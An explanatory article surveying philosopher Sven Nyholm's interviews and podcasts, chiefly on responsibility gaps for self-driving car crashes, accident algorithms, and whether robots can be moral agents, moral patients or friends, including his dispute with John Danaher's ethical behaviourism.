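# Sven Nyholm's interviews and podcasts on robots, AI and responsibility

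## Who Sven Nyholm is and where he has been interviewed

Sven Nyholm is a philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence and robots. According to the curriculum vitae in LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Sven Nyholm*, he received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2012 and then worked at Cologne, at the Eindhoven University of Technology (from 2015) and at Utrecht (from 2019). Since 2023 he has been Professor of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at LMU Munich, and he also leads research on AI ethics as a principal investigator at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML). His earlier work was on Kantian ethics, and his first book, in 2015, dealt with two of Immanuel Kant's tests of right action: whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle, and whether the person treats others as ends and never merely as means. The interviews mostly concern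 his next three books. *Humans and Robots* (2020) is about whether robots can act, bear responsibility or be anyone's friend. *This Is Technology Ethics* (2023) introduces the wider field, and *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which MCML's *Research Group Sven Nyholm* dates to March 2026, is a philosophical introduction to AI. Nyholm told K.B. Miller, publisher of the newsletter AGI Ethics News, that he is also working on a short book about AI and authorship for the Cambridge Elements series (Miller 2026, *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines*).

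### Four terms

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for what it does, such as an adult who runs a red light. A moral patient, or a being with moral status, can be wronged and has interests that count for their own sake. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, because anyone who hurts a baby wrongs it, but nobody blames a baby for pulling hair. The same example seems to have come up when Nyholm appeared on the podcast Parker's Pensées in May 2023. The episode's timed notes, reproduced in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about sven nyholm*, include "Machine and Infants" in the heading for a segment of almost nineteen minutes on moral patients and agents. The distinction matters for robots because a machine might be only one of the two, or neither.

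Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as a mind or feelings, to something that is not human. Pleading with a printer to finish a page is an example. In a 2019 lecture, John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher at the University of Galway who hosts many of Nyholm's conversations, said that people anthropomorphize the weather, trees and computers. He also said that giving a robot eyes can completely change how people interact with it, even if it cannot see.

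A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes an outcome and no human seems to be fairly responsible for it. Suppose a delivery robot that has learned its own shortcut rolls into a cyclist. The shop that owns it never told it to go that way, the engineers could not have foreseen the route, and blaming the robot seems pointless. (A toaster with bad wiring leaves no such gap, since the manufacturer should have caught the fault.)

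The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*. His argument starts from the ordinary idea that people are to blame only for what they can foresee and control. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its behavior changes, and its makers and operators gradually lose the ability to predict it. They can then no longer be blamed for what it does, and the machine can't be blamed in their place. Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic and that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not close the gap.

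Robert Sparrow made the corresponding argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime and asked who could be blamed. He argued that the programmers do not determine what an autonomous system chooses, the commanding officer does not pick the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Because he holds that a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths in it, he concluded that armies should not deploy such weapons.

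Both arguments depend on the machine being fairly independent of the people around it. Nyholm disputes this, at least for self-driving cars. He treats them as partners that humans supervise, and he holds the humans responsible.

### The conversations with John Danaher

Danaher's podcast, *Philosophical Disquisitions*, is the best place to follow how that view developed. Danaher told *The Philosophers' Magazine* that each interview examines a paper or book by the guest in depth. This makes the episodes unusually easy to match with Nyholm's published arguments, but also makes it tempting to assume he said things in an interview that may appear only in the paper.

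Nyholm first appeared in May 2016, on episode 3. According to the show notes at Philosophical Disquisitions, the conversation began with love enhancement (the use of drugs or other biomedical means to strengthen a relationship), went on to whether electrodes implanted in the brain can alter a patient's true self, and reached self-driving cars after fifty minutes. Legal and moral responsibility took up just under four minutes. Danaher added in the notes that Nyholm had worked on brain stimulation with Elizabeth O'Neill and on self-driving cars with Jilles Smids, which neither speaker had mentioned.

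Episode 40, in June 2018, was entirely about self-driving cars, specifically accident algorithms, the rules by which a car responds when a collision is likely or unavoidable. According to the timed notes at Philosophical Disquisitions, the conversation spent nearly twenty minutes on the responsibility gap and whom to blame, including about five on Nyholm's collaborative approach. Responsibility had grown from a side issue into a main theme in a little over two years. The notes don't record how he put the argument or what he conceded under questioning, so those details have to come from the audio.

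The *Philosophical Disquisitions* episode *78 – Humans and Robots*, from July 2020, discussed *Humans and Robots* soon after the book's publication. Danaher's list of topics starts with a football match that Nyholm played against a robot and then covers agency, responsibility gaps, human-robot collaboration and friendship. Near the end, Danaher includes the question of why Nyholm rejects "my theory of ethical behaviourism", the view that a robot which consistently behaves like a being with moral status should have that status.

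That disagreement is much of what makes Danaher a valuable interviewer. He and Nyholm are old friends and co-authors, whose joint papers include *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), and Danaher had read *Humans and Robots* in manuscript. Because he knows the book well and his own theory is among its targets, he is better placed than most hosts to find its weak points. Nyholm had already been the discussant at Danaher's 2019 lecture at Tilburg University defending ethical behaviourism. Danaher afterwards wrote up Nyholm's main objection from memory and called it "probably a fair point". An opponent's summary normally calls for caution, but since Danaher conceded so much to the objection, he is unlikely to have distorted it in his own favour.

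The friendship also has a drawback. Both men take the moral status of robots seriously as a philosophical question, but some of their colleagues do not. In his lecture, Danaher mentions the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the researcher Amanda Sharkey, who he suspects find the debate slightly ridiculous and a distraction from robots that harm people now. A host with that view would have asked different questions.

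### The 2023 series

In 2023 Nyholm and Danaher became co-hosts of *This Is Technology Ethics*, a podcast without guests. In *New Podcast Series*, on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher announced nine episodes that would roughly follow Nyholm's book "in a loose and conversational style". They were meant for a wide audience and for use alongside university courses. In a bonus tenth episode, the hosts answered listeners' questions.

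In the second episode of *This Is Technology Ethics*, Danaher and Nyholm use self-driving cars to ask how ethicists should work, whether by consulting intuitions, running experiments or applying formal theories. The third, on keeping technology in line with human values, starts with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. The fourth is about behaviour change. Episodes 5 to 8 turn to the themes of *Humans and Robots*, covering in order responsibility gaps, moral agency in machines, machines as moral patients, and machines as colleagues, friends and lovers. The ninth is about the future of human dependence on technology.

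Sources give different dates for some episodes of the series, so episode numbers are a safer reference. The notices in MCML's *#nyholm* announce episode 5 on 17 October 2023 and episode 7 on 9 November, while the feed at Philosophical Disquisitions lists both under 19 December. Danaher had set up a separate feed for the series, so the episodes probably came out there first and were added to the main feed in a batch.

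The summaries of these episodes consist largely of questions. The summary of episode 6, for example, includes the questions of whether anyone could create a machine with moral agency and whether that would be desirable, but no answer to either. It is good evidence of what the hosts discussed, but not of what either concluded. The two hosts disagree, so it would be a mistake to attribute a position to Nyholm just because it came up in his series.

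### Other hosts, and what their records are worth

The publication of *Humans and Robots* led to several interview invitations for Nyholm in 2020. In March he returned for an hour and forty minutes to The Dissenter, an interview show where he had discussed cars, love enhancement and sex robots the year before. The host's summary, The Dissenter's *Humans and Robots* (2020), adds two topics to Danaher's list. One is military robots, and the other, which bears on moral status, is whether the way people treat robots affects how they treat one another. In June he spent nearly an hour and a half on Mike Hagan's programme. The note to Radio Orbit's *Dr. Sven Nyholm* (2020) mentions little besides Kant, Danaher and David Gunkel, a philosopher known for work on robot rights.

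His university, Utrecht, then summarised several of these appearances in a few lines. *Can humans be friends with a robot?* reports that he urged openness to new ways of interacting with robots and warned that robots can harm people more easily than they can help them. A press office paraphrased his remarks without separating one programme from another, so the piece confirms little more than their general sense.

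Hosts' notes can also mislead. The notes for a February 2021 episode of the podcast Modern Wisdom introduced him as an assistant professor at Eindhoven, which he had left in 2019. They also advertised a discussion of whether robots may be "sex slaves". Parker's Pensées titled its episode "Should Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?" Neither set of notes suggests that Nyholm chose those words.

Since late 2025 the conversations have turned towards generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Mia Funk interviewed Nyholm for an arts podcast shortly before *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* appeared. The Creative Process' *The Ethics of AI w/ SVEN NYHOLM* quotes one passage from him in print, about what he calls the AI wager, society's very high-stakes bet that AI will turn out well. The rest of the episode is audio. Funk wrote the long introduction, which covers skills, meaning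 and taking credit for a machine's work.

In March 2026 he was a guest on Digdeep, a German-language podcast by his MCML colleague Frauke Kreuter and Christof Horn. MCML's *Digdeep Podcast* (2026) credits him with the claim that the classical theories of Aristotle, Kant and Jeremy Bentham are insufficient to evaluate phenomena such as autonomous systems and digital twins (AI imitations of particular people). This may be accurate, but it is an English summary of a German conversation, and "insufficient" could mean anything from "useless" to "in need of additions". The second reading fits his record better. In 2018 he and Danaher spent about twelve minutes discussing what utilitarian, Kantian and contractualist ethics would imply for a self-driving car, which suggests he thought such theories had something to offer. MCML's *Sven Nyholm Explores the Ethics of Living With Robots* (2026) gives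 even less detail. It announces his appearance on the podcast Art of the Question in July and lists autonomous vehicles, responsibility and robots in the home as topics.

| Date | Programme and host | Main subject | Written record, and what it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2016 | Philosophical Disquisitions 3, John Danaher | Love enhancement, brain stimulation, self-driving cars | Timed notes: topics and their length |
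| June 2018 | Philosophical Disquisitions 40, Danaher | Accident algorithms, responsibility | Timed notes: topics and their length |
| March 2020 | The Dissenter | *Humans and Robots* | Host's summary: topics |
| June 2020 | Radio Orbit, Mike Hagan | *Humans and Robots* | Brief note: topics |
| July 2020 | Philosophical Disquisitions 78, Danaher | *Humans and Robots* | List of questions: topics, and his rejection of Danaher's theory |
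| Autumn 2023 | *This Is Technology Ethics*, Danaher and Nyholm | Ten episodes around the book | Summaries: topics, no conclusions |
| Late 2025 | The Creative Process, Mia Funk | Generative AI, the AI wager | One quoted passage: his words on the wager |
| March 2026 | Digdeep, Frauke Kreuter and Christof Horn | Responsibility, credit, loss of skills | Summary by MCML: paraphrase of his views |
| July 2026 | Art of the Question | Living with robots | Notice by MCML: topics |
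| November 2026 | AGI Ethics News, K.B. Miller | Authorship, consciousness, governance | Edited printed interview: his words, as edited |

Miller's interview is therefore the most reliable source for quotations. It appeared in two parts, on 14 and 25 November 2026, with questions and answers in full sentences. It is still edited speech, with ellipses marking breaks and square brackets marking words that somebody added afterwards. In the second part, a clause in which Nyholm doubts that conscious AI will arrive soon is in brackets, and a reader cannot tell whether he added it himself or Miller condensed a longer remark. The clause agrees with what he says just before it, that nobody yet has a good explanation of consciousness even in humans and animals, so it seems safe to attribute the view to him but not to quote the clause as something he said aloud.

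He also speaks more loosely in conversation than he would in a paper. For example, he tells Miller that Norway gave schoolchildren iPads for ten years, found that they were reading worse and went back to books, though he first says he hopes his source was reliable.

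## Self-driving cars and who is responsible when they crash

### The trolley problem

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think the bystander may pull the switch. In a second version, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think that would be wrong, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. The trolley problem is the question of what explains the difference between the two cases.

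The trolley problem is easy to adapt to self-driving cars. In one version, five passengers will die in a crash unless their car swerves onto the pavement, where it would kill a pedestrian. Somebody has to decide in advance what the car will do, because heavy vehicles moving at speed cannot always stop in time, and people often react too slowly to take over at the last second.

In the May 2016 conversation, Danaher and Nyholm spent about seven minutes on whether the trolley problem is a useful starting point, according to the timed notes at Philosophical Disquisitions. They then discussed responsibility, followed by uncertainty and risk. That November, Nyholm and Smids included both topics among the three differences they identified between trolley cases and real crash planning in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

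One difference is that the bystander at the switch decides alone, in seconds, about a situation in full view, while those who program and regulate cars decide long beforehand, for many cars and situations. They also can't ignore the details that a thought experiment leaves out. Another difference is that trolley stories set aside legal and moral responsibility, which is one of the main questions in real traffic. The last is that the bystander knows exactly who will die on each track, whereas an engineer has only probabilities, because the shape ahead may be a child or a cardboard box and the swerve may fail on a wet road.

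Nyholm later became friendlier to the comparison with the trolley problem. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), he argues that it is almost bound to be useful, because either the trolley cases raise an issue that matters for cars, or working out why they don't helps to show what does matter. The second half of that claim is hard to dispute but rather weak, since a comparison with almost anything could help in the same way.

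### Choosing the rules for a crash

Episode 40 came out in June 2018, three months after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The episode's notes list only its topics, so the arguments below come from a survey article Nyholm published the following month, *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm 2018).

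Danaher and Nyholm discussed who should choose a car's accident algorithm. Some philosophers would let each user choose. Patrick Lin, one of the first philosophers to write about self-driving cars, called this a "terrible idea" because some people might choose on racist grounds. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which society sets limits and people may choose within those limits to be more altruistic than the rules require. He sees one advantage in that people may be easier to hold responsible for a crash if they chose the settings.

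Nyholm doubts that opinion surveys can settle the matter. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people want other people's cars to minimise overall harm but their own car to protect them. Nyholm objects that few people have experience of self-driving cars, and that respondents aren't asked for their reasons. He also points out that nobody could seriously defend one rule for everyone else and another for themselves.

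The episode then covers three ethical theories. A utilitarian wants the greatest overall happiness, and Nyholm points out that this might mean recommending cars that protect their passengers, even if they don't minimise deaths and injuries in each crash. If people refuse to ride in a car that might sacrifice them, and self-driving cars are safer than ordinary ones, more people would use cars that protect their passengers and fewer would die overall. A Kantian would look for a rule that everyone could accept as a universal law and that gives no one an unfair advantage.

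The contractualists Nyholm discusses ask what rules people would agree to out of self-interest. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller think people would agree to minimise harm, since that gives each person the best chance of surviving. Derek Leben thinks people who did not know which person in the crash they would be would choose to protect whoever is most vulnerable. Nyholm rejects self-interest as a starting point. After a crash, he says, people will want to know what moral value justified the car's behaviour, and an appeal to everyone's self-interest doesn't identify one. But he thinks we can learn something from each of the theories.

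### The argument for a responsibility gap

A good accident algorithm still leaves open who should answer for the deaths. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin discuss this for cars in much the way that Sparrow does for weapons. Combined, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The car itself makes the driving decisions that lead to the crash.
2. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it.
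3. The engineers cannot fully predict or control what the car will do.
4. Crashes are so rare that nobody can fairly expect the person inside to stay alert enough to prevent one.
5. Blaming or punishing the car is pointless.
6. So a car can kill someone without anyone being fairly to blame.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would spare the manufacturers for a different reason, because they think liability might discourage companies from building cars that could do a lot of good. This reason is weaker than the third premise, because a company can deserve blame even when blaming it has bad effects. The two also consider blaming users for taking a risk with other people's lives. But all users take the same risk, and only the unlucky ones hit anybody. So they propose that all users share the responsibility through a tax or compulsory insurance. Nyholm suspects many people would find this unsatisfying.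 He cites Danaher's idea of a retribution gap, in which people badly want to punish someone for a death but there is no appropriate person to punish.

### Nyholm's answer

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, mainly attacks the first premise. He begins by arguing that unpredictability alone excuses nobody. If people use a machine that they know to be dangerous and that runs on a randomising algorithm, they are responsible for the harm it does. The gap therefore appears only if the car acts independently in some strong sense. (The example is less help with premise 4. It is reckless to use a machine known to be dangerous, but not to ride in a car that crashes less often than human drivers do.)

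He then distinguishes several levels of agency. A robot that roams a room collecting objects of a certain shape in a bucket has the most basic kind, because it pursues a goal and responds to its surroundings. An agent at the next level also follows rules while pursuing its goal, as a footballer does. The agent may also act under a supervisor who can step in, as a referee can. Responsible agency is more demanding because it requires understanding criticism and either defending what one did or changing it. Nyholm thinks a self-driving car has all of these except responsible agency. It drives to a destination, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can stop or alter it, but it cannot discuss its reasons with anyone.

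Nyholm uses the example of a small child to explain what he means by collaboration. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting on its own. But if the parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to see that the job goes well, the two are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. A self-driving car is like the child raking leaves. The traveller chooses the destination, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car drives, so the car exercises collaborative agency as a partner supervised by humans.

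Nyholm compares a self-driving car to a child whom an adult takes along to rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the adult starts the robbery, supervises it and is the only one who can fully answer for it. Nyholm argues that the humans who initiate, supervise and manage a car's driving are likewise responsible for it.

### Two crashes from 2016

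Nyholm applies this to two real accidents. On 14 February 2016 a Google test car drove into a bus in Mountain View, California, damaging the car but injuring nobody. Google admitted, "We clearly bear some responsibility", and promised to improve the software's predictions of how large vehicles behave. In May that year a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla promised better sensors but described the customer as "always in control and responsible".

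Nyholm thinks both companies' positions can make sense because their cars were supervised differently. Google's engineers monitored the car and changed its software when they weren't satisfied with its driving, so they are responsible for how it drove, including its misjudgment of the bus. Under Tesla's model, the driver is in charge of a particular journey. If the driver is watching and can take over, the driver is responsible for failing to do so. Nyholm notes that by promising to improve the car's sensors, Tesla in effect admitted that its product may have helped to cause the death. He doesn't go as far as saying that Tesla is responsible for the sensors, though that seems a natural addition.

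The Tesla verdict depends heavily on whether the driver could have taken over. In Nyholm's imagined version, a human supervises the car and would step in if necessary. But in his 2018 article, he agrees with Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that human reactions are often too slow. If the driver could see that the truck was a danger only a second before the impact, calling him a supervisor doesn't make it fair to blame him, and premise 4 still stands. Nyholm's account can then direct attention to whoever gave the driver a job that nobody could do.

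Nyholm offers five questions to help divide responsibility: who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who understands how it works. He adds that ownership and professional roles matter too, and he doesn't claim to have a formula. He says the hardest case is a privately owned car that the manufacturer keeps updating, because the owner decides where it goes while the company decides how it gets there.

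### A taxi with nobody at the wheel

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, carries paying passengers in several American cities in cars with no human driver. In October 2025, its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said society would accept a fatal robotaxi crash in return for safer roads, according to Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says* (2025). Even if she is right, that doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the death.

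Nyholm's 2017 paper does not discuss such a service, so the answers in the table are inferences from his five questions. The answers in the Tesla column follow his assumption that the driver is supervising.

| Question | Tesla on autopilot, 2016 | Driverless taxi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who supervises the car while it drives itself? | The driver | The operating company |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The driver | The company; the passenger can at most ask it to stop |
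| Whose preferences about driving style does it follow? | Mainly Tesla's | The company's |
| Who can best observe how it behaves on the road? | The driver on this trip, Tesla over many trips | The company |
| Who understands, at least in outline, how it works? | Tesla, and the driver to some extent | The company |

The account works better for the taxi than for the Tesla. The passenger chooses the destination, as in an ordinary taxi, where nobody blames passengers for the driver's mistakes. The company also owns the taxi, whereas the Tesla belonged to the man driving it.

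Responsibility for a crash is harder to assign when several firms divide up the work, such as when one makes the car, another writes the driving software and a third runs the fleet. Responding to Nyholm in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) accepts that cars may not act independently of humans. She argues that worries about gaps remain justified where several people are involved without any obvious shared collaboration. This seems right but incomplete. Nyholm had already called the question of who is most responsible in such cases very difficult and declined to settle it. Still, being unable to tell which of three firms is most to blame is a different problem from having nobody to blame, and a court or an accident investigator may be able to solve the first.

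Another criticism, from Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* (2020), concerns the word "collaboration". Köhler grants that current AI has supervised agency but denies that people who use it are acting together with it. The objection has some merit, since a self-driving taxi doesn't share its passenger's aim of buying groceries. But Nyholm could probably drop the word without weakening his argument much, because we can still ask who controls the taxi, who can update it and who can take it off the road if we think of it as a sophisticated tool.

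Nyholm concedes that there could be genuine responsibility gaps if humans lost control of advanced robots and could neither stop nor update them. He thinks it is imperative to build cars and weapons that people can control, or at least stop. His denial of the gap therefore depends partly on people meeting this requirement.

### Those who deny the gap altogether

Some philosophers go further than Nyholm, including Daniel Tigard, whom Danaher interviewed in 2020 in the episode after Nyholm's. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that technology has created a responsibility gap, which both pessimists and optimists assume exists. Pessimists want to restrict or ban autonomous systems because of the gap, and optimists want to bridge it. The notes to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?* list three "faces" of responsibility that he and Danaher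 discussed: attribution, accountability and answerability. Roughly, an act is attributable to people if it reflects who they are. They are accountable if others may blame or penalise them for it, and answerable if others may demand their reasons. Given these distinctions, someone may still be responsible in some sense even if nobody deserves punishment.

Tigard also thinks responsibility is flexible enough to apply to machines. Nyholm could welcome this flexibility for humans but would have to resist extending it to machines, because on his account a car cannot give or consider reasons.

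Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI leaves too many responsible people rather than too few. He takes being responsible to mean being answerable. He holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to say that the death has nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

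Kiener then adapts this to a self-driving car. Carol, an engineer, writes software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has bought fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. He rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where each extra person makes the other slices smaller. People who contributed more to the crash may have a stronger obligation to answer for it, but those who contributed only a little are still obliged to answer.

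Kiener's argument is persuasive about what people owe the victims, but it does less to answer Sparrow or Matthias, who were worried about blame. Twenty people could each truthfully explain that they had been careful, and a family that wants someone punished would be no closer to seeing that happen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate a gap in culpability from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, and Kiener's argument does little to close the culpability gap. *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) offers a response, which is to accept that some harms are blameless, in which case the lack of a culprit is not a gap.

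Nyholm could accept most of what Kiener says. In his 2017 paper, Nyholm already treats the hard question as which of several humans is most responsible, and his five questions could help a victim's family decide whom to approach first. But the two would sometimes disagree about who is responsible at all. In another of Kiener's examples, Dan's settings make the car speed up, and Carol's faulty backup system would have made it speed up if Dan's settings hadn't. Kiener says only Dan must answer, because Carol's system didn't cause anything. On Nyholm's approach, Carol seems to remain partly responsible, because she is one of the people in charge of keeping the car safe.

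It is hard to tell whether Nyholm has changed his mind in response to any of this, because neither the reading list for episode 5 of the 2023 series nor MCML's notice of the July 2026 Art of the Question interview includes his answers. The reading list includes Matthias, Sparrow, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, but not Tigard. By then his co-host, Danaher, had argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that such gaps are sometimes welcome. The notice's subtitle, "Exploring AI Ethics Beyond the Trolley Problem", fits Nyholm's long-standing view that trolley cases leave out much of what matters.

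### Why human drivers should be more like self-driving cars

Nyholm has also written about preventing crashes. One of the questions listed for the 2020 *Humans and Robots* episode is why human drivers should be more like self-driving cars. The argument goes back to a paper he wrote with Smids on mixed traffic, where automated and ordinary cars share the road. Danaher links to the paper in the notes to episode 40 at Philosophical Disquisitions.

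Nyholm and Smids start from the conflict between how automated cars and people drive. Automated cars follow the rules strictly and brake gently, while people drive just well enough to get where they are going and often speed. Each is also hard for the other to predict. An automated car may wait at a junction when the driver behind expects it to go, and a human driver can't resolve the confusion by waving or making eye contact with it.

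The usual proposal is to make self-driving cars drive more like people, even with "naughty software" that breaks some rules. Nyholm and Smids object that engineers shouldn't copy habits such as speeding, which are dangerous and wrong. Another option is to leave some tasks to the human driver, provided that most drivers could manage them. They also want to consider changing how people drive, for example by fitting ordinary cars with devices that keep them within the speed limit and alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the car. Their general rule is to copy whichever driving style is morally and legally better on a given point, so they don't ask people to imitate robots in everything.

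An obvious objection is that speed limiters take away drivers' freedom. A Canadian truck driver went to court over an order to use one, claiming that it violated his fundamental freedoms. Nyholm and Smids reply that drivers have no legal or moral freedom to speed, so the device takes away only a physical ability to do something they may not do anyway. This reply is not enough on its own, because people also have no moral right to break a promise to a friend, yet few would want a machine that made it impossible. Traffic is different because other people are in danger, and Nyholm and Smids rely on this when they answer a related objection. Some legal theorists think human dignity involves applying the law to oneself rather than being forced to comply. Nyholm and Smids answer that safety matters more on the road, and that drivers would still have many other rules to apply themselves.

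Nyholm and Smids add that if automated cars prove significantly safer, people who keep driving themselves will have a duty to accept extra precautions. Episode 40 includes the stronger question of whether people would have a duty to hand over driving altogether. In the paper, Nyholm and Smids let drivers choose between switching to an automated car and accepting precautions such as a speed limiter.

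## Whether robots can be moral agents, moral patients or friends

### Moral agents

A robot would be a moral agent only if it could understand criticism and respond to it, which Nyholm thinks self-driving cars cannot do. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops bumping into the cat after a software update has not understood or responded to criticism.

Computer scientists use "agent" much more broadly, usually to mean any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. This may be why the topics for the 2020 *Humans and Robots* episode include what an agent is and why it matters whether robots are agents.

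According to the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Sven Nyholm* (2022), Nyholm argued in a November 2022 lecture that utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics all took human beings as their model of a moral agent and a moral patient, which makes them hard to extend to robots. For example, a robot might hand out medicine in a care home. A Kantian gives moral credit for doing the right thing because it is right, and a virtue ethicist looks for a settled character, including the right feelings. The robot has neither that motive nor such a character. A utilitarian could still say that it did the right thing, since the residents got their medicine, but that wouldn't make it sensible to blame the robot for a missed dose.

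In his published work, Nyholm argues that present robots are agents in a modest sense but not moral agents. The reading list for *Moral Agency in Machines*, episode 6 of the 2023 series, covers the separate question of whether anyone should try to build a moral agent. It pairs Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, who defend the project, with Amanda Sharkey, who doubts that robots can be good.

### Moral patients

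A being that can't understand criticism, such as a mouse, can still be a moral patient because it can suffer. In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm, Friedman and Dale describe four ways a robot might come to matter morally. It might have the relevant properties, such as feelings, or imitate them, or represent a being that has them. Its status might also depend on how people relate to it, as Gunkel thinks.

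Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike consciousness and emotions, but he grants that a robot with them would deserve the same consideration as a person. For the robots we are likely to get, he is more interested in what our treatment of them represents. He thinks a man who beats up a robot that looks like a woman does not wrong the robot, but that the beating may still be objectionable because it represents violence against women and perhaps glamorises it.

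Danaher has described Nyholm's view as close to that of the researcher Kate Darling, who thinks people should treat robots well for the sake of humans. One version of that idea is that beating robots makes people crueller to each other, which psychologists can test. The other is Nyholm's point about symbols, which doesn't depend on the result of those tests, just as spitting on someone's photograph is an insult even if it leads to nothing worse.

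### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face. Sarah Porter, founder of the World AI Summit, joked that she would put her smartphone in a dress, call it Isobel and teach it to walk. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, takes the joke as a challenge, because it implies that a performance can never be enough for moral status. He argues that it can:

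1. If a robot behaves roughly like a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave roughly like such a being.
3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

He says "roughly" because no two people behave exactly alike either, but the robot has to behave this way consistently. What people would owe the robot depends on what it behaves like. If it behaved like a dog, they would owe it what they owe a dog, which might include not wiping its memory or switching it off without a strong moral reason. They would not have to make it a citizen.

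Nyholm rejects premise 1. Danaher reports that Nyholm objected at Tilburg that the argument confuses how we know that a being has moral status with what gives it that status. When someone steps on a dog's paw, we know from the yelp that the dog is in pain, but stepping on the paw is bad because of the pain. If a robot yelps but feels nothing, we have the same evidence without the pain that made the act bad.

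Danaher can accept this distinction. His paper allows that consciousness may be what ultimately gives a being moral status, and claims only that behaviour is sufficient evidence of it. He argues that behaviour is all we have to go on with other people. Even a brain scan doesn't give direct access to a mind, because neuroscientists learned which patterns go with pleasure by asking people in scanners what they felt. He applies this to the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary being that acts exactly like a human but has no experiences. He says we should treat it as we treat anyone else, because we could never find out that it was a zombie. In *What matters for moral status*, a reply to the philosopher Henry Shevlin, he adds that his approach works whichever mental property turns out to matter.

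This is a good reply to anyone who wants proof that a robot has feelings before treating it well, since nobody can prove that another person has feelings either. But it doesn't show that the same behaviour is equally good evidence of feelings in robots and humans. When a neighbour groans, we also know that she has a nervous system like ours, and that ours produces pain. Natesh Ganesh made a similar point after the Tilburg lecture. Danaher had argued that if a scientist found the exact circuit behind human pain behaviour, we wouldn't start doubting the pain, so finding the code behind a robot's pain behaviour shouldn't make us doubt its pain either. Ganesh answered that we already know beings with human circuits feel pain, whereas whether the robot does is the question in dispute.

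Danaher thinks it is prejudice to insist that only mechanisms like ours can feel. He may be right, but someone who believes that silicon might feel pain can still ask why a particular robot groans. If an engineer recorded a groan and wired it to a pressure sensor, pain doesn't help explain the sound. Nyholm's co-author Smids develops this point in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020). He argues that Danaher's theory is strongest when it relies on inference to the best explanation, which means asking what best explains the robot's behaviour. How the robot is built then often becomes relevant. Shevlin also wants both kinds of evidence. According to the notes to Prosthetic Gods' *Are Chatbots Conscious?*, he argues that no single test has ever settled whether an animal is conscious, and that the case builds slowly from behaviour and mechanism.

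Danaher could count all this as "behaviour", which he defines broadly enough to cover brain activity. But if a person's brain activity counts, a robot's circuits and code should count too, and then a robot that merely acts hurt may fail the test. Danaher's reply therefore defends premise 1 only if he widens "behaviour" to include most of what Nyholm wants to examine.

### Friendship and love

Friendship requires caring about someone, but moral status does not. In the Philosophy 24/7 episode *Robot Love*, Nyholm was asked whether humans could have loving relationships with robots, given that many people never find a suitable partner. The episode's blurb doesn't give his answer, but it links to *Robot Sex*, a collection co-edited by Danaher that includes a chapter by Nyholm and Lily Frank. According to Danaher, they argue that what goes on "on the inside" matters greatly to the ethical status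 of such a relationship.

Utrecht University's summary of the 2020 radio interviews paraphrases Nyholm as saying that people care about what others think, and robots have no emotions, so a robot can imitate friendliness but can't create an intimate connection. If a robot asked every evening how your mother's operation went, you might enjoy the question and even look forward to it, but the robot wouldn't have spent the day wondering about her.

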